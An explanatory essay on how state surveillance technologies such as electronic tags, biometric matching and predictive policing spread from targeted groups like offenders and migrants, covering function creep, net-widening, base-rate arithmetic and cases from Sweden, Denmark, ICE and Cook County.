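# How monitoring technology spreads from targeted populations to everyone

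## How people are tagged, identified and scored

Governments monitor particular people with three kinds of technology. Electronic monitoring tracks a person's location or behaviour through a worn device or phone app that the state requires them to use. Biometric identification recognises a person by a bodily trait such as fingerprints, DNA, iris or face. Predictive policing uses data to estimate where crime will happen or who will be involved, and police then act on the estimate. States often used these technologies first on prisoners, migrants, colonial subjects, the poor or suspected offenders. A targeted population is the group on whom a state first uses a monitoring technology, by law or in practice.

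The common claim that monitoring of a targeted population always spreads to everyone is a hypothesis about history. Any technology that stayed with its first targets, spread only partway or was later scaled back is a counterexample.

*People on Electronic Monitoring* (Zhang, Kang-Brown and Kotler, 2024), a study for the Vera Institute of Justice, argues that American tagging often extends control over people who would otherwise be free, which criminologists call net-widening. That claim could be true even if tags never reach the general public.

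### Tags and phone apps

In England and Wales, about 28,700 people had an electronic monitoring device on record in March 2026, according to the National Audit Office's *Electronic monitoring* (2026), though that count includes some whose devices had been disconnected for two weeks or more. The Prisoners' Advice Service gives the split as 57% location tags, 31% curfew tags and 18% alcohol tags. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some people wear two tags.

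A curfew tag shows only whether its wearer is at home, not where they go when they are out. A base station in the house polls the tag by radio and raises an alert if the tag fails to respond or the signal is too weak. EDRi's *Electronic monitoring using GPS tags* describes a procedure in which the control centre phones the wearer after several alerts within a set period. If nobody answers, the centre may ask the police to visit the house.

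A GPS tag works out its position from satellite signals, can log that position every minute or so, and sends the log to a control centre over the mobile network. It may send the log much less often than it records positions. One manufacturer's manual gives a sending interval of one hour in active mode and six hours in passive mode. Software then compares the log with the wearer's conditions. The Ministry of Justice's *Technical note* (2026) lists exclusion zones, attendance at appointments and "trail monitoring", a record of the wearer's whereabouts at all times. Positions are usually accurate to within about ten metres, but a signal that bounces off a tall building can cause an error of 100 metres or more, which is enough to make a compliant wearer appear to be inside an exclusion zone. The wearer must also charge the tag for an hour every day. The government's guide for wearers, *Electronic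 tags*, warns that a flat battery is a potential breach.

Stored trails can also be searched by place and time to find tags. In a document that EDRi quotes, Essex Police described giving the contractor a place and a time and learning whether any tags had been there. This kind of use can lead to function creep, a gradual change in a data system's purpose.

Alcohol tags measure the alcohol in the wearer's sweat every 30 minutes. The tag sends its readings once a day, at a set time when the wearer has to be within ten metres of a base station, so a drink may go unreported for hours. Courts in England and Wales can use the tags to enforce a total ban on drinking for up to 120 days.

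US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains and deports migrants, monitors some people through a phone app, SmartLINK, instead of an ankle tag. According to ICE's *Alternatives to Detention*, the app compares a selfie with photographs taken at enrolment and may take a single GPS reading at login or at a scheduled check-in. A missed check-in automatically alerts a case specialist or an officer. In March 2025 the app covered about 160,000 of the 184,000 people in ICE's programme, according to *Understanding experiences with compulsory immigration surveillance in the U.S.* (Owens, Eiger and colleagues, 2025). The balance has since shifted towards ankle tags. Scripps News' *The big and growing business of ICE ankle monitors* (2026) reports, from the contractor's own figures, that the number of people on ankle devices rose from 17,000 in 2025 to 54,000 by August 2026.

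An alert from any of these devices goes first to a desk worker, who is usually not a police officer. In England and Wales, the company Serco runs a 24-hour monitoring centre, where staff review every alert before deciding whether to send the details to an official. Police respond for people on court bail, probation officers for prison leavers and people serving sentences in the community, and the Home Office for migrants. The wearer may get a warning or new conditions, or be sent to prison or immigration detention. Zhang and colleagues report that in the United States, private vendors often notify the agency, and that wearers can be jailed for an uncharged battery or late payment of the monitoring fee.

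The response to a breach is slower than many people imagine, including some who work in the system. Serco's contract allows it between 29 and 53 hours after a breach, depending on the time of day, to send officials the evidence file. In February 2026, it sent the file within 20 hours of the alert on average. The National Audit Office found that nobody had defined how quickly police should then act. The contract provides a faster service only for fewer than 100 very high-risk people.

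A review for the Ministry of Justice estimated that electronic tags generate between 530,000 and 3 million alerts a year, or very roughly 20 to 100 for each wearer. Software errors caused 3% to 10% of them. Between 10% and 50% went to officials as potential breaches. Officials recorded an outcome for only about a quarter of those, and nearly half of the recorded outcomes were that no further action was taken. Ranges this wide suggest that the government has no firm count of the alerts its tags produce. The government was also reviewing some 8,900 cases in which the records showed a live tagging order but no tag. Some of those were outdated records, and others involved people who should have been wearing a tag.

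### Matching a body to a record

Biometric identification begins with enrolment, when someone takes a reference sample, such as a photograph, a set of fingerprints or an image of the iris. Software turns the sample into a template, a list of numbers that describes the trait. Later, a camera or scanner takes a new sample, the software makes a second template, and a comparison program scores how similar the two templates are.

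The system treats two samples as the same person if their score is at or above a match threshold. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk on the testing programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the threshold as something the system's owner sets to carry out a policy. A higher threshold lets fewer strangers through as matches but turns away more people who are who they say they are. The same software can be used to unlock a phone or investigate a murder, and the right balance may differ between the two.

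In one-to-one verification, the system checks a claimed identity by comparing a person with a single stored record. SmartLINK works this way, and the error that harms its users is a false rejection. Owens and colleagues cite documents showing that 56% of face check-ins failed in ICE's 2016 pilot of the app, whereas the agency now claims 98.5% accuracy. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since bad light or a poor camera can make a check-in fail even if the comparison software is good. If the remaining 1.5% were all genuine users whom the app rejected, one round of check-ins by 160,000 people would produce 2,400 wrongful failures. A failed check-in can lead to stricter monitoring or detention.

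One-to-many search compares a sample from an unknown person with every record in a database, which specialists call a gallery. An investigator can set the threshold at zero and review the best few candidates, perhaps eight. This search always produces names, even if the person in the picture isn't in the gallery. In what engineers call "lights out" identification, the system reports only candidates above a high threshold, and no one reviews the result before it is acted on.

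Modern face search is very good under the right conditions. Grother put his own 2004 portrait into a gallery of 12 million other people and searched it with ten algorithms. They ranked the portrait first even when the search photograph was from 2014 and showed his head turned 90 degrees. He considers success nearly certain when a recent leading algorithm searches with an unmanipulated image of decent quality and the gallery holds a photograph of the same person that is not too old. Twins remain a problem, and using a single threshold for everyone exposes demographic groups to different risks of mistaken identity. When one algorithm compared young men at a single worldwide threshold, false matches ran from about 1 in 24,000 for men from one region to about 1 in 1,550 for men from another.

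Larger galleries produce more false matches because each search involves a comparison with every record. If the false match rate were one in a million per comparison, about what Apple claims for Face ID, and errors were independent, a search of 12 million records would return 12 strangers on average. With 10,000 records, it would take a hundred searches to return one stranger on average.

Testers of search systems count false hits per search. A stricter match threshold reduces false hits but makes the system miss more people it should find. In results NIST posted in May 2026 for one iris algorithm, with 500,000 people enrolled, the algorithm missed 0.51% of those people when the threshold allowed a false hit in 1 of every 100 searches, and 0.61% when it allowed 1 in 1,000. The increase was small because two irises together distinguish people so well. With blurred faces in a crowd, a stricter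 threshold causes a larger increase in misses.

### Forecasting places and scoring people

Predictive policing also compares a score with a threshold, but the score is a prediction, and there is no stored template to check it against.

Place-based systems divide the map into small cells and use the type, location and time of past reported crimes to estimate where crime is most likely in the next shift or week. Commanders then send patrols to those cells. People who live there may meet more officers even if they don't appear in the data.

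Person-based systems attach the estimate to a named person. They use records about individuals, typically their arrests, convictions, past victimisation and known associates, to produce a score or a ranked list. Police may use the result to decide whom to visit, stop or supervise more closely.

Both kinds rely on police records, which are an incomplete record of crime. A burglary is recorded if the victim reports it, but drug possession is mostly recorded when an officer searches someone, so the count depends on where officers were and whom they chose to search. A model trained on arrests therefore partly predicts police activity. If police use its predictions to direct patrols, the new arrests are added to the data and can seem to confirm the predictions.

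Someone must also decide how high a score counts as risky. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, treat this as a dilemma that no ruler can solve with better technology, because a lower threshold flags more innocent people and a higher one misses more real threats. They add that people change their behaviour once they learn which signals the authorities watch, and that local officials have reasons to falsify the figures. They write about authoritarian states looking for dissidents, but a city police force trying to identify future gunmen faces the same trade-off.

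### What a flag is worth when targets are rare

How far to trust a flag depends on the base rate, the share of the population that has the trait the system is looking for. Suppose a system scans 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are real targets, and correctly classifies 99% of targets and 99% of everyone else. It flags 99 of the 100 targets. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900 people, which produces 9,999 false positives. About 1% of the 10,098 people it flags are targets.

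The accuracy figure is correct, but it describes how the system performs on people whose status is already known. A police officer who receives a flag needs to know how likely the flagged person is to be a target. If *p* is the base rate, that probability is 0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*)). When *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Checking all 10,098 flagged people at half an hour each would take about 5,000 hours, nearly all of it spent on innocent people.

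The result changes if the same 100 targets sit in a shorter list of people whom investigators already have reason to suspect.

| People scanned | Real targets | Targets flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 99 | 9 | 92% |

The software is the same in every row, so all the improvement comes from the police work that shortened the list. The method can also fail without anyone noticing, because no scan will find a target whom investigators left off the list. A shorter list helps only if the base rate is higher inside it than outside. If the authorities fill it with migrants or poor people for reasons unrelated to the offence, the base rate may be no higher, and a flag will be no more reliable than before.

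Better technology can also help, but only to a point. Anastasopoulos and Lian, who use the same rate of one target in 10,000, argue that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic. That seems too strong for biometric matching, where engineers have cut false matches by orders of magnitude. The false-positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000 for even half the flags in the million-person scan to be right. The iris algorithm at its stricter setting, 1 in 1,000, would still produce about ten wrong flags for every right one. Their argument is more convincing for predictions of behaviour, where the records are poor and the people being watched adapt. They themselves distinguish between confirming a known suspect's identity, which AI does well, and sifting millions of people with no prior grounds for suspicion.

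A street camera with a watchlist of 500 wanted people still examines every face that passes. A short list reduces the chance of a mistaken match for each passer-by, but the base rate, which is the share of passers-by who are on the list, is close to zero on an ordinary street.

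## What counts as spread

Monitoring spreads when it covers more people, when officials are allowed to use it for more purposes, or when they need less suspicion as grounds for using it on someone. A single reform can make all three changes, but many do not, so two people arguing about "expansion" may be talking about different changes.

Swedish phone-tapping law spread by covering more people. Markus Naarttijärvi, who wrote his doctoral thesis on Swedish surveillance law, describes the history in *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). From the early 1970s, the authorities could tap phones to prevent terrorism, without a past crime to investigate. They could tap only the phones of suspected members of terrorist organisations whom Sweden wanted to deport but could not safely send home, usually at most three people a year. A 2007 law gave the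 Security Service a similar power over anyone it had particular reason to think would commit terrorism or certain other serious crimes.

The grounds for using the 2007 law then spread too. Evidence of a crime that hasn't happened yet is hard to find, and an evaluation concluded that the Security Service struggled to meet the law's standard. In 2015 the legislature lowered it to a "significant risk" that the person would take part in such crimes. Even less was required for someone linked to an organisation that posed such a risk, who only had to be likely to support the organisation's crimes.

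Newborn screening is an example of monitoring that spread to new purposes. The programmes began by testing for one inherited disease, phenylketonuria. According to *Mission Creep in Newborn Screening and DNA Forensics*, they gradually expanded to a much broader range of conditions, and some kept the babies' samples. Screening was meant for every baby from the start, so it could hardly spread to more people.

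Monitoring can also become more detailed without spreading. In the 1960s, Swedish phone metadata consisted of the numbers someone called from a landline. Today it can include a mobile phone's location minute by minute. Naarttijärvi found that legislators had nevertheless reused their analysis of the loss of privacy, almost word for word, for decades. A more detailed record of the same person, for the same purpose and on the same grounds, is not spread as defined here, though it may well matter more to that person than spread would.

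### Four meanings of "everyone"

The claim that monitoring eventually reaches everyone could mean that everyone wears the device, that everyone is enrolled, that everyone is scanned, or that everyone could be looked up.

The strictest definition of spread requires everyone to wear the device. Tagging is far from meeting it, since fewer than one resident in 2,000 in England and Wales is recorded as having a tag.

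Enrolling everyone would mean holding a reference sample for each person. The Danish police DNA database held profiles of more than 110,000 people by 2017, about 2% of the population.

Scanning means that a sensor examines everyone who passes, whether or not they have a record. In *The Surveillance Society* (1985), the American sociologist Gary Marx argued that video cameras, metal detectors and electronic markers on shop goods were making everyone a target, "not just a few suspects". He calls such monitoring categorical, meaning that it needs no cause, unlike particularized surveillance.

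Lookup means that records exist on everyone and an official can search for any person's. A 2012 Swedish law gave police access to phone records, including past locations, if the information could be of "particular importance" in preventing or detecting crimes that carry at least two years in prison. Almost everyone with a phone has such records, though police never open most people's.

A technology can reach everyone in one way and hardly anyone in another. A street camera scans every passer-by but enrols only the people on its watchlist. The burdens also differ. Wearing a tag is a daily nuisance, while being scanned carries a small risk of being stopped by mistake. Someone officials can look up may notice nothing for years, until an official takes an interest or a new government changes the rules.

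### When spread is also creep

Hundreds of publications a year refer to function creep, but the Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops found that nobody had written a paper about the concept. In *The concept of function creep* (2021), he defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in a data system's proper activity (roughly, what the system is supposed to do).

A transformative change is a change of kind. Using a police database of burglars to vet job applicants makes it a different sort of database, whereas adding another thousand burglars only makes it bigger. The change is imperceptible if each step towards vetting looks like a small extension of existing use. That also makes it contestable, because nobody debated whether to allow a change of kind they hadn't recognised.

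Innovation can transform a system as much as creep can. Koops writes in a longer abstract of the paper that creep differs because people object both to the change and to the failure to acknowledge it as one that needs discussion. If a police force starts vetting teachers against its burglary database, the change is an innovation, good or bad, when the force announces it and explains why, but creep when it comes about through a series of small exceptions.

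The word "creep" is also an accusation. A critic who uses it is suggesting stealth, and claiming that a seemingly gradual change has crossed a line and that a debate is overdue. The accusation can be correct even if the debate ends with everyone approving the new use. Whether a technology has spread is therefore mostly a question of fact, but calling the spread creep also involves judging whether anyone openly acknowledged the change. The definition also doesn't specify who must fail to notice the change. The officials who make it usually do notice, so it makes most sense to ask whether it was imperceptible to the people who could have objected, such as legislators, judges and those whose data the system holds.

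In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Arif Kornweitz argues that creep is the "modus operandi" of any algorithmic system, not an exception. Developers build face recognition and similar systems to be repurposed. A system that controls entry to a company's grounds can later track attendance or check whether workers wear masks. People who call this creep, he argues, treat a routine event as a malfunction and imply that somebody had the system under control. They also accept the original purpose as correct without asking who chose it and whom it protected.

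His main case is the World Food Programme, which stores biometric data on people who receive food aid. When it announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data company with ties to US intelligence, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would suspect them of supplying data to American agencies and retaliate. The programme said Palantir had no access to the personal data. The workers were in more danger even though no one had changed what the database did.

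Kornweitz is right that software seldom has a natural purpose, but Koops's definition depends on the purpose people agreed to, which they can write into a law or contract however adaptable the software is. If anything, adaptable software makes a written purpose more necessary. Kornweitz also presents Koops's definition as technical, which seems unfair, since Koops relates function creep to policy spillovers and ratchet effects as well as to technology. The objection about purpose is stronger when the agreed purpose is vague. If a law allows a system to be used for "public safety" from the first day, the system's uses can multiply for decades without departing from that purpose.

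### Surveillance creep and net-widening

Scholars were writing about surveillance creep long before Koops's paper. *Reassembling surveillance creep* (Bøge and Lauritsen, 2017) cites Marx's 1988 book *Undercover* for the idea. The book is about undercover police work, which needs no database. *The Invisibilities of Social Control* (Deflem, 1992) summarises the book as showing that more agencies took up undercover methods and used them against more types of crime. The goals of undercover work also grew, from gathering information to taking part in crimes or posing as an easy victim.

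Marx (2012), in *Your Papers Please*, describes a surveillance tool as having a "career". It may creep or gallop into new settings, where it acquires new goals and users. It may also undergo what he calls constriction, when a previously unregulated tactic is limited or prohibited. One of his examples is the 2008 US law against genetic discrimination.

Marx's "surveillance creep" covers a case that Koops's definition leaves out. If a second city buys the cameras that a first city already uses, the technique has spread, even though neither city's system has changed its function. Marx also allows for fast, open expansion and for retreat. But his term gives no way to tell an objectionable new use from a harmless one.

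Neither idea covers what would have happened to a person without the technology. The sociologist Stanley Cohen made that the central question in *The Punitive City* (1979), a study of programmes that kept offenders out of prison or steered young people away from the courts. He argued that many of them added to the existing system, so that people already in it got more intervention, which he called "thinning the mesh". Others drew in people the system would have left alone, which he called "widening the net".

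Police who caught a teenager used to either let them go or start formal proceedings. Diversion programmes gave police a third option. Using it for teenagers they would otherwise have prosecuted reduced the reach of the courts, but police could also use it for teenagers they would otherwise have sent home. Cohen cites a survey of eleven Californian projects in which only 51% of clients had been diverted, while the rest went through more processing than they would have otherwise. In an English study of community service orders, only half of the offenders would otherwise have gone into custody. Someone who broke a programme's rules, for example by missing a therapy group, could end up in custody without having committed a new offence.

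*Visions of Social Control* (Cohen, 1985) extended the analysis to two decades of crime control and to the gap between what reformers intended and what they got. Cohen's question is the hardest to answer from official figures, because a count of people in a programme does not show where they would have been without it. Net-widening is also narrower than the other ideas because it applies only to measures offered as milder alternatives, so it is little help in explaining a camera in a shopping street.

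### Hard cases

When a court lets a defendant wear a tag instead of going to jail, the device has spread to one more person. Whether state control has also spread depends on Cohen's question. If community service is any guide, 100 new tags might mean 50 people kept out of jail and 50 people put under a control they would otherwise have escaped. The wearer's consent doesn't settle the matter, since almost anyone would prefer a tag to a cell. *Soft Surveillance* (Marx, 2006) calls such bargains "mandatory volunteerism". The scheme becomes creep if officials still call it an alternative to jail after they have started tagging people whom no court would have jailed.

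Someone who buys a phone with a fingerprint reader has also enrolled in a biometric system, but on most phones the template stays on the device and is used only to let the owner in. This spreads the technology but does not count as a spread of state monitoring. That would change if police gained access to the templates, or the power to make owners unlock their phones. Phone readers could also help state monitoring spread later, if *Privacy Nicks* (2024), a law review article, is right. It argues that small, repeated exposures make people resigned to surveillance, and that the legal threshold for a violation then moves, because courts and legislators look to what people expect when they set it.

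Breath tests for all drivers are a clear case of spread, though they look harmless by comparison. If police who could test only drivers they suspected of drinking gain the power to test everyone at a checkpoint, the purpose stays the same, but they test more people and no longer need suspicion. In the terms used above, everyone who passes is scanned and nobody needs to be enrolled. This is not creep if the legislature said plainly what it was doing. It is also not obviously wrong. Marx (2015), in *Surveillance Studies*, points out that waiting for cause lets many hidden violations go unpunished, while searching everyone burdens the innocent, and he thinks there are good arguments for either approach. Testing everyone also makes it harder for an officer to single out drivers because of how they look.

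Spread by open vote doesn't seem to count as creep. In 2004 about 6.7 million Californians voted for Proposition 69, which expanded a state DNA database set up for people convicted of very serious, violent crimes. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, calls it a radical expansion. It was certainly spread, but Marx's "gallop" describes it better than "creep" because people could hardly miss a campaign that needed 373,816 signatures to reach the ballot.

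Legislatures sometimes approve creep that has already happened. The Danish parliament intended its DNA database for a short list of serious crimes, and nobody had mentioned burglary in six years of debate. Bøge and Lauritsen describe how police on the island of Bornholm found a loophole in the autumn of 2000. They could not store the profile of a person charged with burglary, but they could store unidentified DNA from any crime scene, including saliva on cigarette butts and soft-drink bottles. They then compared each burglary suspect's DNA with those traces, without enrolling the suspect. One early match led to 44 counts of burglary and theft, and most other police districts copied the method. By 2004, unidentified profiles from burglaries far outnumbered all other profiles in the database. In 2005, parliament voted openly to let the police enrol burglars, five years after the database's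 use had changed in kind.

A series of votes can also amount to creep if legislators present each step as nothing new. In 1988 a Swedish committee accepted preventive phone tapping of foreigners awaiting deportation and wrote that "to make further exceptions is out of the question". When the government proposed the wider law of 2007, it cited the rules for these foreigners as a precedent. Although every step was public, the Verfassungsblog article counts the reforms as function creep. That seems right on Koops's definition, because legislators voted on the change without acknowledging how large it was.

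### The test

We can tell whether a monitoring technology has spread by comparing the people it first covered, the purpose and the grounds with those of today. The comparison for the Danish database follows.

| | In 2000 | By 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covered | People charged with terrorism, homicide, sexual assault, battery or arson; about 400 profiles after six months | People charged with any offence that can bring 18 months or more in prison; over 110,000 profiles |
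| For what | Investigating those crimes in Denmark | All types of police investigation, and some searches for foreign police forces |
| On what grounds | A criminal charge | A criminal charge |

The database expanded to cover far more people and purposes. The grounds for enrolment did not expand, because police still had to charge someone first, although the offence could be much less serious. An account of spread has to describe practice as well as law. The statute made burglary a purpose of the database in 2005, but police had been using it for burglary since 2000.

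## Electronic monitoring: from convicted offenders to migrants and people awaiting trial

The electronic tag began as a way to reward people for turning up to work or therapy. In the mid-1960s, the psychologists Ralph and Robert Schwitzgebel lent portable radio transmitters to volunteers around Boston, including young offenders and psychiatric patients. Receivers in the neighbourhood picked up the signals, so the researchers could check whether a volunteer had attended. Courts and prisons showed little interest in the system.

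In 1983 Jack Love, a judge in Albuquerque, New Mexico, became the first to use a tag as part of a sentence. He had seen a Spider-Man comic strip in which a villain tracks the hero with a bracelet, and he persuaded a computer salesman to build something similar. The first wearer had broken his probation and had to spend a month at home. So before any large group had worn the tag, its purpose had changed from rewarding people for turning up to catching them when they left.

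Other courts copied Love, and within a few years some were tagging people on parole or awaiting trial. In 2004 Congress gave Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) $3 million for an "alternative to detention". The resulting programme had about 1,300 people in April 2005, according to Zhang and colleagues. BI, the company that runs it, started out in the 1970s selling a device that farmers used to monitor cattle, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ICE moves to shackle some 180,000 immigrants with GPS ankle monitors*.

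### The American count

No American agency counts everyone on electronic monitoring, so Zhang and colleagues requested figures from the federal courts, the federal prison service, all 50 states and 802 counties, and took ICE's numbers from public data. The counties included every large urban one and a random fifth of most other counties, grouped by region and by how urban they were. Of the 802 counties, 531 supplied data. For the rest, the researchers assumed the same level of tagging as in similar counties that had replied. The figures cover only adults, on a single day at the end of June.

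An estimated 254,700 people in the United States were on electronic monitoring in 2021, or about one adult in 1,000. Courts, prisons and probation services monitored 150,700 of them, and ICE monitored 103,900. The total had grown nearly fivefold from about 54,000 in 2005, while the number of people in jails and prisons fell by 16%.

The estimate is uncertain. Only 57% of the randomly chosen counties replied, and those with no programme may have been more or less likely to answer than the others. The 2005 figure also comes from a different method, a survey of 11 tagging companies by the Pew Charitable Trusts. For the criminal courts in 2015, Pew found more than 125,000 people on tags, while Zhang and colleagues found 109,100. If the company survey also gave a higher figure in 2005, growth was somewhat faster than fivefold, so the difference in method doesn't undermine the trend.

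The number of people the criminal justice system monitored nearly tripled between 2005 and 2021. The number ICE monitored rose about eightyfold, accounting for roughly half of the total increase. In 2022, ICE was monitoring 360,000 people, more than twice as many as the entire criminal justice system was monitoring in 2021.

Most of those 360,000 people did not wear a monitoring device. In November 2022 about 266,000 people in ICE's programme used the SmartLINK phone app and 18,000 reported by voice over the telephone. ICE's data listed another 52,000 on GPS, but that number is doubtful because GPS covered less than 2% of the caseload by March 2023, and ICE has more than once told researchers that data it had posted was wrong.

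Phone apps made it cheap to monitor people who would not otherwise have been tagged. The prison service in Virginia uses an app to monitor the people it considers lowest risk, who confirm their identity by face and voice and answer questions about drug use. It had two people on the app in 2018, nearly 5,000 in 2020 and 11,000 cases in 2022. Over roughly the same period, the number of people it monitored with GPS tags rose only from about 500 to 700. Some users may well have preferred the app to the face-to-face meetings with an officer that it replaced.

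New devices also spread from one targeted population to another. ICE was the first agency in the country to test BI's tracking smartwatch, in May 2023, and a county court in Ohio began testing it a few months later.

### What the ratio can and cannot show

In 2005, ICE electronically monitored one person for every 15 it held in detention. By November 2022, it monitored about 340,000 people and detained 30,000, a ratio of 11 to one. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of net-widening.

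Whether they are right depends on what ICE would have done with those 340,000 people without a monitoring programme. It could not have detained most of them unless Congress had paid for many more beds. The highest detention figure Zhang and colleagues give for the preceding years is about 55,000, in August 2019. If ICE had held that many people in 2022, it would have detained 25,000 more than it did, or 7% of those it was monitoring. At that capacity, replacing detention can explain only a small part of the programme's size.

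The other 93% would not necessarily have been left alone. ICE requires most undocumented immigrants to attend hearings or check in at an office while their cases proceed, and it monitors only a minority of them electronically. Many of the people it enrolled in 2022 had just crossed the border during a surge. Without the app, officials might have released them with an appointment letter, or they might have released fewer of them. The ratio doesn't show which would have happened, because it is the same in either case.

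The ratio also reflects both how many people enter a programme and how long they stay. Suppose 1,000 people a month enter detention and stay for one month, while another 1,000 a month start monitoring and stay for 20. On any given day, 1,000 people would be in detention and 20,000 on monitoring, a ratio of 20 to one, even though equal numbers entered each. The Amica Center, which gives migrants legal help, found in 2024 that the average time in ICE's programme had risen while enrolment fell, and that some field offices kept people in it for more than two years.

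The ratio of people monitored to people detained has since dropped to less than three to one. Enrolment fell from a peak of 378,000 to about 183,000 by mid-2025, and detention later reached a record of about 70,000. Because the ratio also falls when ICE detains more people, a lower ratio doesn't prove that ICE has become more restrained, and a higher one doesn't prove net-widening.

County figures have the same problem. Between 2020 and 2021, the number of people on tags in Austin, Texas, rose by 189 while the jail population fell by 245, which looks like substitution. In Detroit, tags rose by 41% and the jail population by 60%, which looks like net-widening. But the Detroit jail had emptied early in the pandemic and was probably filling up again. In San Francisco, tagging of people awaiting trial has grown by 308% since 2020, after a court ruling on cash bail, according to the Harvard Gazette's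 *San Francisco has fewer pretrial detainees in jail. But at what cost?* Zhang and colleagues cite a report that found the city's jail population was higher than before tagging expanded. The city could have fewer pretrial detainees and a larger jail population, because not everyone in jail is awaiting trial.

### ICE since June 2025

On June 9, 2025, ICE ordered its staff to put GPS ankle tags on everyone in its Alternatives to Detention programme "whenever possible", and wrist-worn trackers on pregnant women. That July, about 24,000 of the 183,000 people enrolled wore ankle tags, while 84% used only the programme's app. *ICE expands use of ankle monitors for immigrants in Alternatives to Detention*, the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary of a legal complaint about the order, reports that the order also forbids staff to release people on their own recognizance or under supervision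 without a device.

ICE counted 53,192 people on ankle tags on July 11, 2026, according to *Over 50,000 People Are on ICE Ankle Monitors* (Kocher, 2026). That is close to the contractor's figure for August, which Scripps News reported, and more than double the 20,012 in ICE's first count under the current administration. It may not be a record, because Zhang and colleagues found nearly 56,000 people on GPS in September 2019, before the app replaced most of the tags.

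Total enrolment hardly changed during this expansion, so it was mainly the grounds for monitoring people that widened. ICE used to weigh a person's criminal record, compliance and health when deciding how closely to monitor them, and a federal watchdog found in 2022 that people who complied generally moved to lighter monitoring. Lawyers now report that fully compliant clients are getting stricter monitoring with little explanation. In late July 2026, hundreds of Haitians in Ohio with Temporary Protected Status, a permission to stay for people from countries in crisis, received letters telling them to report to an office in Cincinnati. Kocher writes that many of them left with an ankle tag.

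ICE disputes part of this account. Its spokeswoman told the newspaper that officers still decide case by case. The share of people on tags gives her some support, since about 70% of participants had no ankle tag a year after the order if enrolment is still near 183,000. A shortage of devices could also explain this, because the contractor had old stock and was having to expand production. *Ankle Monitor Surge in Chicago Leaves Asylum-Seeker in Constant Fear* (Focal News, 2026) quotes a Department of Homeland Security statement that called the programme the most "cost-efficient" way to make people comply with immigration proceedings. ICE was also tagging people without criminal records before the order. *ICE steps up surveillance of immigrants with increased electronic monitoring* (Daly, 2026) describes a 21-year-old mother in the San Francisco area who has no criminal record and had worn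 a tag for almost two years by August 2026.

Court cases have produced documentary evidence of what would have happened to particular people without an ankle tag. RFK Human Rights' *N.N. v. McShane* describes a man whom an immigration judge had ordered released on bond with no further conditions. ICE did not appeal, but after his release it called him to an appointment and put a tag on him. The judge's order shows that without the tag he would have been free. On November 10, 2025, a federal court in Pennsylvania ordered ICE to remove all the monitoring, finding that the agency had denied him due process and broken its own rules.

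A class action filed in June 2026 in Washington, DC, challenges the order itself. According to the Amica Center's *Lawsuit Targets New ICE Rule Causing Widespread Harm Through GPS Monitoring* (2026), the plaintiffs include pregnant women and nursing mothers whom ICE had already judged to be neither a danger nor likely to abscond. If that is accurate, they too are clear cases of net-widening. The lawyers want the court to strike down the policy and restore individual decisions. The case was still open in late September 2026. Lawyers tend to choose plaintiffs with strong cases, so these plaintiffs may not be typical, and nobody knows how many of the 53,000 wearers are in the same position.

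### What tagging does to people awaiting trial

The best evidence on the effects of electronic tagging comes from Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. In June 2013, when the county jail was overcrowded, judges there gained the option of sending defendants home with a tag at no charge. They soon used it in 29% of cases. *Release, Detain, or Surveil?* (Rivera, 2022), an economics paper from Columbia University, compares tagging with both jail and ordinary release.

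Judges tag different people from those they release or jail, so simply comparing the groups' outcomes would mislead. Rivera used the court calendar to avoid this problem. One judge handled all the cases on a given day, and seven judges shared the work on an irregular schedule, so a defendant's judge depended on the day of the hearing. Because only some judges favoured tags, similar defendants got different treatment by chance, and differences in what happened to them afterwards can be attributed to that treatment. The main sample has 51,348 felony cases from July 2013 to December 2015.

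| Effect of a tag, in percentage points | Compared with release | Compared with jail |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a court date | −5.5 | +7 |
| New criminal case before trial | +7.1 | +16 |
| Prison or jail sentence at the end | No clear effect | −4.9 |

Defendants released with a tag missed more hearings and picked up more new cases than they would have in jail, as one would expect. Most of the extra crime was minor. They were also less likely to be sentenced to incarceration, perhaps because people in jail are under more pressure to plead guilty. Rivera concludes that the tag is probably an adequate substitute for jail. He also reports savings of about $40,000 per defendant from less future crime, but those come almost entirely from a few murder charges. When he assigned murder a lower cost, the savings fell to $71.

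The tag did much less good for defendants who would otherwise have been released without one. It cut missed court dates by almost half, but text-message reminders also reduce them and are far less intrusive. New cases rose, and the largest part of the increase, four percentage points, was charges for breaking the conditions of the tag or "escaping" from it. Leaving home is not an offence for a defendant on ordinary release. The rest may reflect better detection, since crimes by people under house arrest are easier to notice. Using a second method, which estimates the effect on the average defendant instead of on those whose treatment depended on the judge, Rivera found slightly fewer new cases for minor crimes. Under assumptions he calls very generous, the tag prevented less than $10,000 worth of crime per defendant, and the true figure could be zero.

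The value of a tag therefore depends on Cohen's question about where the wearer would otherwise have been. Rivera found that judges tagged some defendants they would otherwise have released and some they would otherwise have jailed. He used records from before judges had this option to score how likely each defendant was to be jailed, and the people with tags fell between those whom judges released and those whom they jailed. Timothy Evans, then Cook County's chief judge, similarly described tagging in 2025 as "something of a middle ground", according to the Circuit Court of Cook County. Rivera's study does not establish how many wearers came from each group, but it shows that not every tag in the county replaced time in jail.

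These numbers may not hold elsewhere. They come from a working paper that Rivera later revised, and the programme combined a radio tag with strict house arrest, whereas ICE's GPS tags usually let people move within a set area. Cook County is also unusual. It had two tagging programmes under separate agencies, while some jurisdictions use no tags at all before trial, according to the county's review of its own system (Cook County, 2022).

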